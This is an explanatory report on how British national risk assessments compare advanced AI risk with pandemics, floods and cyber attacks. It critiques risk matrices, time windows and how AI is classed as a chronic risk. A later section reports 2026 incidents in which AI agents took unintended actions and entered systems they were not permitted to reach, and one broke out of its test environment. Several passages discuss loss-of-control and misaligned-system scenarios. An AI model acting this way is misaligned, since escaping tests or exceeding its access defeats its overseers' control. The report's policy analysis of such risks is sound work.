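# How governments rank advanced AI risk against other public safety risks in national assessments

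## How a national risk assessment compares unlike dangers

In a national risk assessment, a government uses common scales to compare the dangers that could seriously harm its population. A typical assessment covers floods, infectious diseases, industrial accidents, terrorism, cyber attacks and war. The published version, or the list of risks inside it, is called the national risk register. Vlek (2013) writes in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* that the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had been among the leaders in this work since 2007. By 2013, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States also had assessments.

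Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems (also called frontier AI), is a recent addition to national risk assessments and is hard to fit into them. It has only a short record of past harm on which to base estimates, it can cause harm through other dangers already on the list, and its worst imagined outcomes are far larger than most of what the scales cover. Some of this difficulty comes from AI itself, but a good deal of it comes from the assessment method.

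### What the comparison is for

Governments make these assessments mainly to prepare for emergencies. The British register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is intended for "risk and resilience practitioners", people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) describes its scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

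A risk register needs a representative range of dangers more than a complete list, because very different events can cause the same problems, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or a loss of power and water. The British government builds general capabilities to deal with those problems whatever caused them. Each risk in the British register also has an owner, usually a department, which must assess its likelihood and impact. Listing a risk therefore means that an official has to answer questions about it, and for a new subject like AI that may matter as much as the score.

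Ranking risks is a more contested purpose. *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, by the New Zealand-based critics Boyd and Wilson, examines how the choices behind an assessment change the order of the risks in it. In a summary of the paper, they list the proper aims of an assessment as a shared understanding of risks and priorities, stronger local capacity, and the discovery of common consequences. They add that some governments explicitly intend to set priorities by ranking risks, on assumptions they do not always state.

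### From a danger to a point on a grid

A national risk assessment begins by screening out some risks. An earlier internal British method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, describes the tests. An accident or natural hazard generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack needed credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable to it. The harm had to be large enough to pose a major response challenge, and the scenario could not duplicate the consequences of a likelier one. Officials put risks that failed these tests "under review", and one listed reason for failing was too little evidence to assess the risk. A danger could therefore stay off the register without anyone having judged it small. Sam Hilton, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential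 Risk, made a similar complaint to Parliament. *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which drew on Hilton's twelve interviews with civil servants, argued that the assessment does not explore high-uncertainty risks, or unlikely risks of very high impact, well enough.

Once a risk is included, its owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. This makes the entries comparable, since it would be useless to compare a mild flood with an extreme fire. But the rest of the assessment applies to that scenario and not to the hazard as a whole, so the result depends heavily on which extremes the owner considers plausible. Boyd and Wilson cite a 2023 study by Kevin Kohler, who compared nine national assessments and found that Covid-19 had already exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most national risk assessments.

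The owner then estimates how likely the scenario is to happen at least once within a set period (in Britain, five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious acts). Estimates for storms and accidents are based on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that assessors weigh the attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result into a percentage so that a terrorist plot and a heatwave can be compared on the same scale. These percentages are often less reliable than they look. In Boyd and Wilson's example, the Swiss assessment put the chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 a year in 2015 and, after a new mathematical analysis, at 1 in 1,700 a year in 2020.

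Impact is harder to score because deaths, blackouts and diplomatic damage have no common unit. British assessors score seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They then combine the scores into one overall number. Tens of billions of pounds of damage and more than a thousand deaths both score 5, so the people who set the scale have in effect judged them equally bad.

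Experts from industry, charities, universities and government review the draft. They supply missing information, mark areas of uncertainty and help resolve inconsistent scores. Each score gets a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions in the analysis. The individual entries show the uncertainty as lines extending from a dot.

Finally, assessors place each risk on a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid with bands for probability and harm. The British scales are logarithmic. Each likelihood band covers chances about five times greater than the band below it, so rare and common events fit on the same grid.

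### Acute risks, chronic risks and the three groups of AI risk

These steps suit some dangers better than others. An acute risk is a discrete, time-limited event, such as a dam collapse, a bombing or an outbreak, that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that does gradual harm and can make acute risks more likely or more severe. Antimicrobial resistance, for example, kills people every year without any single event to respond to. It would also raise the death toll of a pandemic, because antibiotics would fail against the secondary infections.

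A chronic risk is already happening, so it is hard to ask how likely it is to "happen" in the next five years. The older British method got round this by writing the scenario as an increase in the problem over a set period, but the government later abandoned that approach. Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The UK Government now handles them separately because of their systemic and enduring nature, which it says makes the usual probability-and-impact scoring less effective. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk. It also requires the owners of acute risks to show how chronic risks, including AI, feed into their scenarios.

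"AI" is a very broad heading, though. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the research that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, divide the risks into three groups:

- Malicious use, in which people use AI to do harm. The report covers fraud and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
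- Malfunctions, in which the system itself goes wrong. These run from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and regaining control is very costly or impossible.
- Systemic risks, meaning effects on society as a whole from widespread use. The 2026 edition treats labour markets and human autonomy.

A government that classifies all AI risk as acute, or all of it as chronic, will misdescribe at least one of the three groups. Malicious use mostly harms the public through acute risks that already have entries, so a government can account for it by raising the likelihood it assigns to a cyber attack or by widening that scenario. Gradual damage to employment or autonomy fits the definition of a chronic risk well. Loss of control is harder to classify. It might start as a discrete event, like an acute risk, but its definition includes cases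 where control never returns, and an emergency plan assumes a recovery phase.

### What the grid hides

A simple measure for comparing risks is expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. The scores below are for two hypothetical risks over the same period and use the bands in the British register.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 10% | 0.5% |
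| Deaths if it happens | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 200 | 5,000 |
| Likelihood score | 4 (5–25%) | 2 (0.2–1%) |
| Fatality score | 5 (over 1,000) | 5 (over 1,000) |

On the matrix, A and B have the same impact and A is more likely, so a reader who treats the matrix as a ranking must put A first, even though B's expected deaths are 25 times higher.

This comparison uses the fatality scale the UK Government published in 2025, in which 1–8 deaths score 1, 9–40 score 2, 41–200 score 3, 201–1,000 score 4, and more than 1,000 score 5. The 2026 edition seems to have kept it, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives "moderate" as up to 200 fatalities, which matches the old score of 3. Deaths are only one part of the overall impact score. If A killed 2,000 people and did little other damage, its combined score might fall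 to 4, and the grid would then show a trade-off instead of a clear order. B's score can't exceed 5, whatever other damage it does.

The reversal comes entirely from the top fatality band having no upper limit, not from the use of logarithmic scales. Each lower band's limit is five times that of the band below it. If the scale continued this way, band 5 would stop at 5,000 deaths, 6 at 25,000, 7 at 125,000, 8 at 625,000 and 9 at a little over three million, and B would score 9 for fatalities. Adding two scores on logarithmic scales is roughly the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. A would total 4 + 5 = 9 and B would total 2 + 9 = 11, putting B two steps ahead. Each step is a factor of five, so the gap represents a factor of 25, which is the true ratio.

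There is a similar problem at the other end. The lowest British likelihood band takes in everything under 0.2%. B would still have more expected deaths than A if its chance were 0.1%, and fewer if its chance were 0.01%, but both of those score 1. A rare catastrophe therefore goes into a cell that is open-ended in both directions, and the grid has least to offer on exactly the events for which the size of the numbers matters most. Many of the worst AI scenarios would belong there, if they got onto the grid at all. (Whether anyone can put a defensible probability on them is a separate dispute. Expected harm needs one, and the tidy 0.5% in the example should not suggest that such figures are lying around.)

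Real registers show the same compression. In the 2026 British matrix, a pandemic that makes half the population ill shares a cell with the failure of water infrastructure, and the matrix doesn't show which is worse or by how much. Water infrastructure failure reached the top impact band after new analysis of its effects on essential services. Boyd and Wilson plotted six invented risks and found that three clustered towards the high-priority corner, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of another. They also report Kohler's finding that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories on roughly the scale of Covid-19, and even those could not distinguish Covid-19 from something worse.

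They propose replacing the grid with a list of risks ranked by expected harm, for agreed scenarios over an agreed period. That would put B above A, but the ranking would still be open to dispute. When they varied the scenario, the time horizon (one year or fifty) and the discount rate on future harm (zero or 3%), the order of the six risks changed in seven of eight analyses. A list of expected deaths looks more exact than a grid but depends just as much on such choices.

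### Cox's criticism and the case for the matrix

The standard critique of risk matrices in general is by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzes their mathematical properties and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

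That second error can also occur within closed bands. The British scale gives a 6% chance of 210 deaths and a 4.9% chance of 950 deaths the same fatality score of 4, but it gives the first a higher likelihood score, even though its expected deaths are about 13, compared with 47 for the second. On a scale where each closed band spans a factor of five, two risks with the same impact score can be misordered when the lower-ranked one has up to just under five times the expected impact of the other. This ratio has no limit when both risks fall in the open top band.

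Cox's harshest finding is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning worse than a coin toss, when the likely risks are mild and the rare ones severe. Because the likelier risks do less harm, the right order depends on exact magnitudes, which the matrix's bands discard. Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's argument for general readers, notes that this pattern is quite common. National registers don't have to follow it (the British one has a pandemic near the top on both axes), but every rare global catastrophe a government added would bring its register closer to it.

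Cox also argued that nobody can objectively categorise the severity of an uncertain consequence, so different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. He added that the categories cannot support an effective allocation of money to countermeasures.

Defenders of the matrix concede much of this. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, repeats Cox's list of limitations and agrees that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a separate reply to the paper, Talbot objects that its one table of consequences is a poor example and that it lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. This is a fair answer to the complaint about subjective ratings, because well-defined bands reduce disagreement. But it doesn't address the ranking errors, since Risks A and B were ranked in the wrong order even though their bands were precisely defined and published.

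A better defence is that emergency planners use the matrix to decide how to prepare for risks, and use other tools to divide up a budget. The method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry supports this reading. According to the paper, risks in the red zone probably need plans of their own, while officials can cover limited and moderate risks through general planning for common consequences. For significant but less likely risks, officials should make an evidence-based judgement between the two approaches. Risk B would belong to this last group, so officials would have to consider how to prepare for it, and its place in the matrix would not mean it was less important than A.

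But the same paper also calls the assessment a "planning and prioritisation tool", and the UK Government's 2026 guide tells practitioners that common scales help them to compare threats accurately and "prioritise their actions". Staff time, exercises and stockpiles cost money, so deciding which risks to prepare for first is already a rough way of setting a budget. The defence holds for a planner choosing between a specific flood plan and a general one, but it is much weaker for a minister who assumes that the country's largest risks must be those in the top right-hand corner of the matrix.

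## The United Kingdom's register of acute risks

The British government published the current National Risk Register on 14 July 2026. The register leaves out some of the classified assessment behind it. In its guide to the new edition, the government says, when discussing war and global instability, that it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. The public version has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

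The public matrix has fewer points than that, 73 in all. They are numbered from 1 to 65, with a few numbers split into variants (53a, 53b and 53c are the three kinds of flooding). Some points must stand for several risks, unless the government has left some risks off the matrix. Cyber attacks seem to share a point, since the guide uses the number 11 for a wide variety of them.

Each point falls in one of five likelihood bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. The five impact bands are minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. The overall impact score is based on the most severe consequences across the seven kinds of harm. According to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website, the register includes only risks that could do substantial damage at a national level.

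### The highest-ranked risks and the new ones

A pandemic and a failure of water infrastructure that cuts off drinking water are the only risks rated both catastrophic and 5–25% likely. No catastrophic risk is in the highest likelihood band, which is over 25%. Terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places are in that band but one impact band lower, and the matrix has no rule for deciding whether that makes them a greater or lesser risk. A national power cut is also rated catastrophic, but much less likely.

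The lack of a precedent doesn't by itself keep a danger off the register's matrix, which matters for AI. The pandemic entry concerns what the government calls "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen. The register also scores a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than the UK and its allies, although no nuclear exchange has ever started that way. Pandemics recur, so assessors have a rough frequency to start from. Nuclear miscalculation is the closer parallel to loss of control over AI, because in both cases assessors have to reason from near misses and from how the systems work.

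In July the government removed one risk, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, and added several. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* puts the number of additions at seven. Between them, that announcement and the guide name eight:

- interference in the democratic process
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
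- a cyber attack on police systems
- disruption of data infrastructure from other causes
- "digital resilience failure", modelled on the global IT outage of July 2024
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

(The difference may come from how the government counts linked scenarios.)

The three new cyber attacks all score 5–25% for likelihood and moderate for impact. Infosecurity Magazine reports the label for that likelihood as "highly unlikely", while the guide calls the same band "High" when it describes the pandemic. Both labels are defensible, since a one-in-five chance of a national disaster is alarming even though the disaster probably won't happen. But a reader who relies on the labels could think a pandemic is far likelier than a cyber attack when both are in the same band.

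The water entries show that a risk's rating depends heavily on how officials divide up a danger. The register rates a general failure of the water system as catastrophic, but rates a cyber attack in which a water company loses control of its equipment as only moderate, even though recovery would take months for a large population. The register has separate scenarios for separate causes, and each scenario's owner decides how far to assume the damage spreads. If the government accounts for AI by adjusting existing entries, the register will include only the harm from AI that the owners of those entries have already imagined.

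### AI outside the matrix and inside other entries

None of the new entries is about an AI system. The government still classes AI as a chronic risk, so it does not appear on the matrix.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios of AI loss of control. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) made no commitment. He wrote that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept a separate AI risk register that included loss-of-control scenarios. The additions the government announced five months later did not include loss of control. This suggests that the 2026 edition, like the one before it, has no scored entry for AI itself.

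In principle, AI affects the scores of other risks. The guide gives the example of cyber attacks. AI can automate the launching of attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people carry them out. The likelihood score should rise because more people could mount an attack, and the impact score could rise if faster attacks give defenders less time to react. The Cabinet Office also linked the new cyber entries to a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI.

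There is a good case for this arrangement, because a hospital whose computers have stopped working needs the same help whether or not the attacker used AI, and the register exists to prepare that help. An "AI" entry would also duplicate the consequences of existing entries, which was one of the older method's grounds for leaving a risk out. In November 2026, for example, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The authorities had not identified the attacker. The government had taken some services offline, as a planner would expect in any cyber attack.

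The arrangement hides the size of AI's contribution. Suppose that AI tripled the chance of some attack from 8% to 24%. The risk would stay in the 5–25% band, and its point on the matrix would not move. The problem gets worse when AI affects many risks at once. If ten independent risks each have a 6% chance of happening within the window, the chance that at least one happens is 46%. If AI raises each to 8%, that chance becomes 57%, but all ten points stay where they were, so a minister comparing the two matrices would see no difference.

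Since risk owners have to take AI into account in their scenarios, the classified assessment may well contain estimates of this effect, but the public can't see them. In April 2026 four MPs from different parties wrote to ask for the analysis behind the chronic technology risks, including the "use and capability of artificial intelligence" (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026). If the government published even a rough figure for each entry, with and without AI, outsiders could check whether its preferred treatment captures the risk or divides it among so many entries that it goes unnoticed.

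### How the treatment developed from 2023

The public register described AI as a chronic risk well before the 2026 edition. The 2023 edition was the first to follow the structure and content of the classified assessment, according to IEMA's *National Risk Register highlights climate and biodiversity crisis as key threats* (2023), an article from a professional body for environmental managers. The foreword to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) named AI as one of the technologies "transforming our world", with both opportunities and risks. A short passage later in the register described AI, without scoring it, as a chronic risk that might increase disinformation or, if the country handled it badly, reduce economic competitiveness.

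The next edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), came out that January and changed the schedule more than the treatment of AI. The government had previously reassessed its risks in large periodic rounds. It now moved to what it calls a dynamic process, reassessing risks more regularly as the situation changes. AI remained a chronic risk, and six months later the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* covered it more fully.

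The classification stayed the same through three editions, while AI systems went from mostly answering questions to working alone for hours or days. Since 2023, the government's preparations have moved towards treating at least part of AI risk as acute, although officials may have chosen the right category that year. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI in September 2026, described £115 million for two programmes, one of them to build a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold "quicker and wider" than the ones governments are designed for.

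Such an incident would meet the government's own definition of an acute risk. The spending shows that officials can prepare for something without a register entry, which weakens the claim that leaving AI off the matrix leaves the country unprepared. The spending also makes it harder to defend classifying AI only as a chronic risk. Local planners and businesses work from the public register, so they have no scenario for the event that central government is now preparing for.

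### Two years or five

An entry for loss of control would need a time window before it could have a likelihood score. The UK Government assesses malicious risks over two years and all other risks over five, explaining in the guide that malicious threats can change much more quickly.

The choice of time period can change a risk's score without any change in the danger. A risk with a 2.5% chance of happening each year has a 1 − 0.975² = 4.9% chance of happening at least once in two years, which is in band 3. Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.975⁵ = 11.9%, which is in band 4. The table extends this calculation to every band, for risks whose annual chance stays constant.

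| Annual chance | Score over two years | Score over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.04% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04–0.10% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10–0.20% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.20–0.50% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.50–1.02% | 3 | 3 |
| 1.02–2.53% | 3 | 4 |
| 2.53–5.59% | 4 | 4 |
| 5.59–13.4% | 4 | 5 |
| Over 13.4% | 5 | 5 |

The government plots malicious and non-malicious risks on one matrix, so two risks in the same band can have quite different annual chances. A cyber attack in band 4 has an annual chance of 2.5–13.4%, while an accident in the same band has a 1.0–5.6% chance. Someone who assumed the two were equally likely would underrate the attack by a factor of about two and a half.

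Most dangers clearly belong in one window or the other. A criminal who uses AI to break into a bank is a malicious threat, and a power station that fails in a storm is not. An AI system acting outside human control is harder to place because it has features of both. Narayan's statement describes several incidents from the summer of 2026, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took serious actions that their operators had not intended. Some agents got into real computer systems they were not supposed to reach. One exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment.

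No human attacker ordered these intrusions, so the usual method for assessing malicious risks, which starts from the attacker, is hard to apply. Assessors could try to estimate an AI system's "intent", but they would be guessing at something that changes with each new model and task. The causes look more like those of accidents. All the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with misconfigured environments or deliberately reduced safeguards, and Narayan believes that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. But the affected organisations still suffered break-ins, so an owner who wrote the scenario as an accident would need to take most of its consequences from the cyber attack entries.

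The pace of change is another reason not to classify AI risk as an accident and assess it over five years. According to Narayan, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well ahead of that trend. If the doubling continued, task length would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,100-fold in five. The second figure shows that a five-year estimate would mostly be about systems that don't exist yet, though it shouldn't be read as a forecast. The government chose the shorter, two-year window for malicious threats because they change fast.

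A two-year window has the opposite fault, since it would leave out most of a growing risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a serious loss-of-control event is 0.5% in the first year and doubles every year. The total chance is 1.5% over two years, in band 3, and 14.7% over five years, in band 4. The five-year total is nearly ten times the two-year total, whereas with a small, constant annual chance it would be about two and a half times. A two-year score would be easier to defend, but planners would learn very little from it about the years when they most need to be ready.

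A simple fix would be to publish both scores for any risk that fits neither category. Readers could then see how much the time window affected the risk's position, although the harder problem of estimating annual probabilities would remain.

### Two inquiries and what the government changed

The government adopted the five-year window after criticism that it didn't look far enough ahead. In its December 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning objected to a two-year horizon and to the amount of secrecy around the classified assessment. It thought the process neglected unlikely events with very large effects, a complaint Sam Hilton also made in evidence. It wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a government chief risk officer, so that people outside the responsible departments could challenge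 those departments' judgements.

The government replied in 2022 and accepted some of this. By the 2023 edition, it had adopted a five-year window for accidents and natural hazards, kept the two-year window for malicious acts, and brought the public register much closer to the classified one. It did not set up the independent office, and the Cabinet Office still runs the assessment.

Extending the assessment window from two years to five improves estimates of slowly changing flood risks more than estimates of AI risk. AI may become a serious danger only after several more generations of technology, and assessing that possibility requires a method for reasoning about future systems, which a longer window doesn't provide. The committee's concern about unlikely catastrophes also remains partly unaddressed, because the lowest likelihood band still covers everything under 0.2%.

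The Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, published in July 2024, that officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic. They had also concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease when they should have given more thought to stopping its spread. The register before Covid-19 included a scenario for new infectious diseases, but it involved far fewer deaths than the influenza one. The register therefore had no scenario for a new disease on the scale of an influenza pandemic.

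The Inquiry recommended that the government consider a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, including how risks combine, how long-term risks interact with emergencies, how to prevent an emergency, and who would be most vulnerable in one. The government replied in January 2025, the month it published that year's register, and several changes since then match these recommendations:

- The pandemic scenario no longer depends on influenza. The guide adds that the share of the population falling ill could be higher or lower than the 50% it assumes.
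- Owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks worsen acute ones. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, another written answer, adds that at every update officials are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks.
- A specialist panel examines how emergencies create or worsen vulnerability, and central government has new mapping tools to find places where people may need extra support.

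The assessment is still based on reasonable worst-case scenarios, which is where the Inquiry's criticism applies most directly to AI. An owner asked to write one scenario for loss of control could describe an agent that escapes from a test, disrupts some services for a week and is then shut down. That would fit the scales, and an assessor could use the incidents of 2026 to estimate its likelihood. Or the owner could describe systems that people never bring back under control, which would exceed the top impact band by an unknown amount and might fail the plausibility test. If only the first scenario went into the register, AI would probably rank near the other cyber risks, and readers might assume that the government had considered the second and judged the risk small.

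Separate entries would avoid that mistake. The register already does this for some dangers, with one entry for a national power cut and others for smaller failures. Separate entries alone would not address the Inquiry's point about prevention. Emergency services can reduce the harm from a flood after it begins, but if nobody can regain control of an AI system, most of the useful work has to happen before the incident. That work would fall to people such as AI developers and security engineers, who have little to do with local emergency planning.

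## The United Kingdom's separate assessments of AI

The British government does much of its work on AI risk outside the National Risk Register. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers AI as one of 26 long-term challenges, and *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five ways the technology might develop by the end of the decade. The government also keeps an internal AI Risk Register. The two published documents contain no probabilities, so readers can't tell from them whether the government considers AI more dangerous than a pandemic or a flood. The AI Risk Register may contain that comparison, but ministers have described it only in outline.

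### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published the Chronic Risks Analysis on 8 July 2025 as its first assessment designed for medium- and long-term risks. The Cabinet Office wrote it with the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. They consulted departments and outside experts to choose the 26 risks, then grouped them under seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. AI is in the technology group with cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of a few global technology companies, and end-to-end encryption. (Officials were still reviewing encryption at the time, so the document analyses only 25 of its 26 risks.)

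Officials assessed each risk in three steps. They gathered evidence from published research and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They then looked ahead, using existing government scenarios or, where none existed, holding workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

This process doesn't estimate the likelihood of risks, score their impact or rank them by importance. The closest it comes to a ranking is the UK Government's count of direct links between risks. Challenges to international institutions affect the largest number of other risks and vulnerabilities, because countries need those institutions to deal with problems like climate change and terrorism. Threats from hostile states have the most links overall, including effects on 11 acute risks. Terrorism, cyber security and climate change tie for second. Officials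 did not single out AI as highly connected.

The count gives every link the same weight, so this result does not amount to a low ranking for AI. AI's possible use in designing a biological weapon is one link, and so is its use in making fraud more convincing. A danger with a single route to catastrophe would have a lower count than one with ten routes to minor harm.

The analysis is more useful for studying how risks combine. In its workshop exercise, a group picks several chronic risks, possibly at random, and writes short scenarios in which they interact. The group follows one scenario's consequences over 20 years and then decides what to change now. In the example, criminals use AI to design ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), so attacks become more frequent and severe. Firms try to hire more people to defend their systems, but too few workers have the skills.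 The harm comes from AI and the labour market together, so scoring the two risks separately would leave it out.

### What the AI entry covers

The analysis's entry on AI focuses on frontier AI, although many of the same risks apply to less capable systems. It lists biased decisions, data poisoning (planting harmful data to distort a system's outputs), fraud, child sexual abuse material, and the use of personal data in training. For the future, officials worried about disinformation, job losses that could reduce tax revenue, and an arms race that would make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

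Officials linked AI to seven other risks, five chronic and two acute. The chronic risks are organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the power of global technology companies, and disproportionate harm to vulnerable people. The acute risks are a cyber attack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. In the examples for the acute risks, AI helps to design a biological weapon and to run a more sophisticated cyber attack.

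The entry never mentions loss of control. The closest it comes is a warning that AI could advance faster than safety measures, and it gives no example of a system acting against its operators' wishes. Of the three groups of AI risk that Bengio and colleagues describe, it covers malicious use and systemic risks fairly well, but only milder malfunctions, such as biased outputs. The public register seems to have no scored entry for AI either, so loss of control appears to be missing from both of the government's main public risk assessments.

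The entry is also out of date. It describes systems that generate content, pass exams and make images from text, and its figure for the growth of computing power used in training (doubling every three to four months) comes from a 2023 review. The government now updates the acute register as risks change, but it plans to publish the next Chronic Risks Analysis by the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. That timetable is too slow for AI, although it is reasonable for a risk such as an ageing population.

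### The AI Risk Register

In his answer to Parliament, Jarvis mentioned loss-of-control scenarios only in connection with the AI Risk Register. He said the register covers the "full spectrum" of AI risks to the country, across national security, defence, the economy and society.

Jarvis did not say how many scenarios there are, what period they cover, how much harm they involve or whether officials score them. The government does not appear to have published any part of the AI Risk Register.

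It is also unclear who owns the register now. In February 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government has since reorganised its departments. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent that September by the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, is addressed to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and a new business, innovation, science and trade department. If the register moved with the minister, the Cabinet Office may now help run both it and the classified assessment behind the National Risk Register. That would make it easier to put the two on a common scale, though there is no public sign that anyone has done so.

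Some secrecy is justified because a detailed scenario could show an attacker where the country is weak, and some of the evidence may come from companies that shared it in confidence. But the National Risk Register also has a classified source, and the government still publishes outlines of very sensitive scenarios. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) describes entries in the 2023 edition on a cyber attack that shuts down nuclear sites and another that disrupts gas supplies for up to three months. The government could probably publish a paragraph on loss of control, with a likelihood band, without revealing more than those entries do.

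Secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing the government's ratings of AI risks with its ratings of other risks. If the AI Risk Register rated loss of control as "high", that could mean high compared with other AI risks, such as deepfakes, or high compared with a pandemic. Finding out which was meant would require access to both assessments, which a minister might have but an MP or a local emergency planner would not.

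Outsiders also have a harder time checking the assumptions. For the acute register, panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review each risk, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on emergency planning. Jarvis did not say whether the AI scenarios go through a similar review.

Much of the government's technical evidence on AI comes from the AI Security Institute. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute studies cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and the ability of AI systems to act autonomously. It relies on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. In September, the radio station LBC's report *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cited a Financial Times story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater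 safeguards* reported that by October the institute again had early access to major American models. If the AI Risk Register relies on these tests, a company's refusal to share a model could leave a gap in the government's assessment when the technology has changed most.

### Five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed public account of what the government thinks could happen with AI. The office wrote it with the AI Security Institute and the science department to update scenarios it had prepared in 2023.

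For the original set, the office worked with more than 70 experts. They identified five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how safe it would be. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office removed implausible or contradictory combinations, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition has six factors, because the office separated job losses from how widely people use AI.

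| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Safety and control | Economy and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures contain most harms | Little growth; job losses in certain sectors |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures fail to contain many harms | Modest growth; considerable job losses |
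| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | International standards keep systems mostly secure | A boom, with many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | People no longer oversee most tasks | Widespread job losses; most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Misaligned systems, whose aims differ from their makers', pose severe risks | Substantial growth; widespread job losses |

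AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but it does much more damage in Open Frontier, partly because more people have access to it and security is weaker. A government that waited for much more capable AI before planning for serious harm would be unprepared for Open Frontier.

The Government Office for Science concludes that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harms if governments do not intervene. This conclusion describes unmanaged risk, because all five scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against them. The office also lists AI systems operating outside human control among the risks that could do significant damage even without dramatic improvements in capability.

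Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, wrote forewords to both this document and the Chronic Risks Analysis. They came out less than a year apart, but only the later one discusses AI systems escaping human control. The register of acute risks came out a month after the scenarios and still treated AI as a chronic risk.

The AI scenarios describe the state of the world in 2030, including good outcomes as well as bad ones, whereas each scenario in the register describes one harmful event, such as a power cut, which officials can score for likelihood and impact. The office did not estimate how likely each AI scenario was. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities, and more data would not resolve the uncertainty.

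Officials could use the five scenarios to show how much a risk score depends on assumptions about AI progress. They couldn't simply assign each scenario a percentage likelihood, because the scenarios overlap. The office expects the real future to include parts of all five, and one scenario could turn into another.

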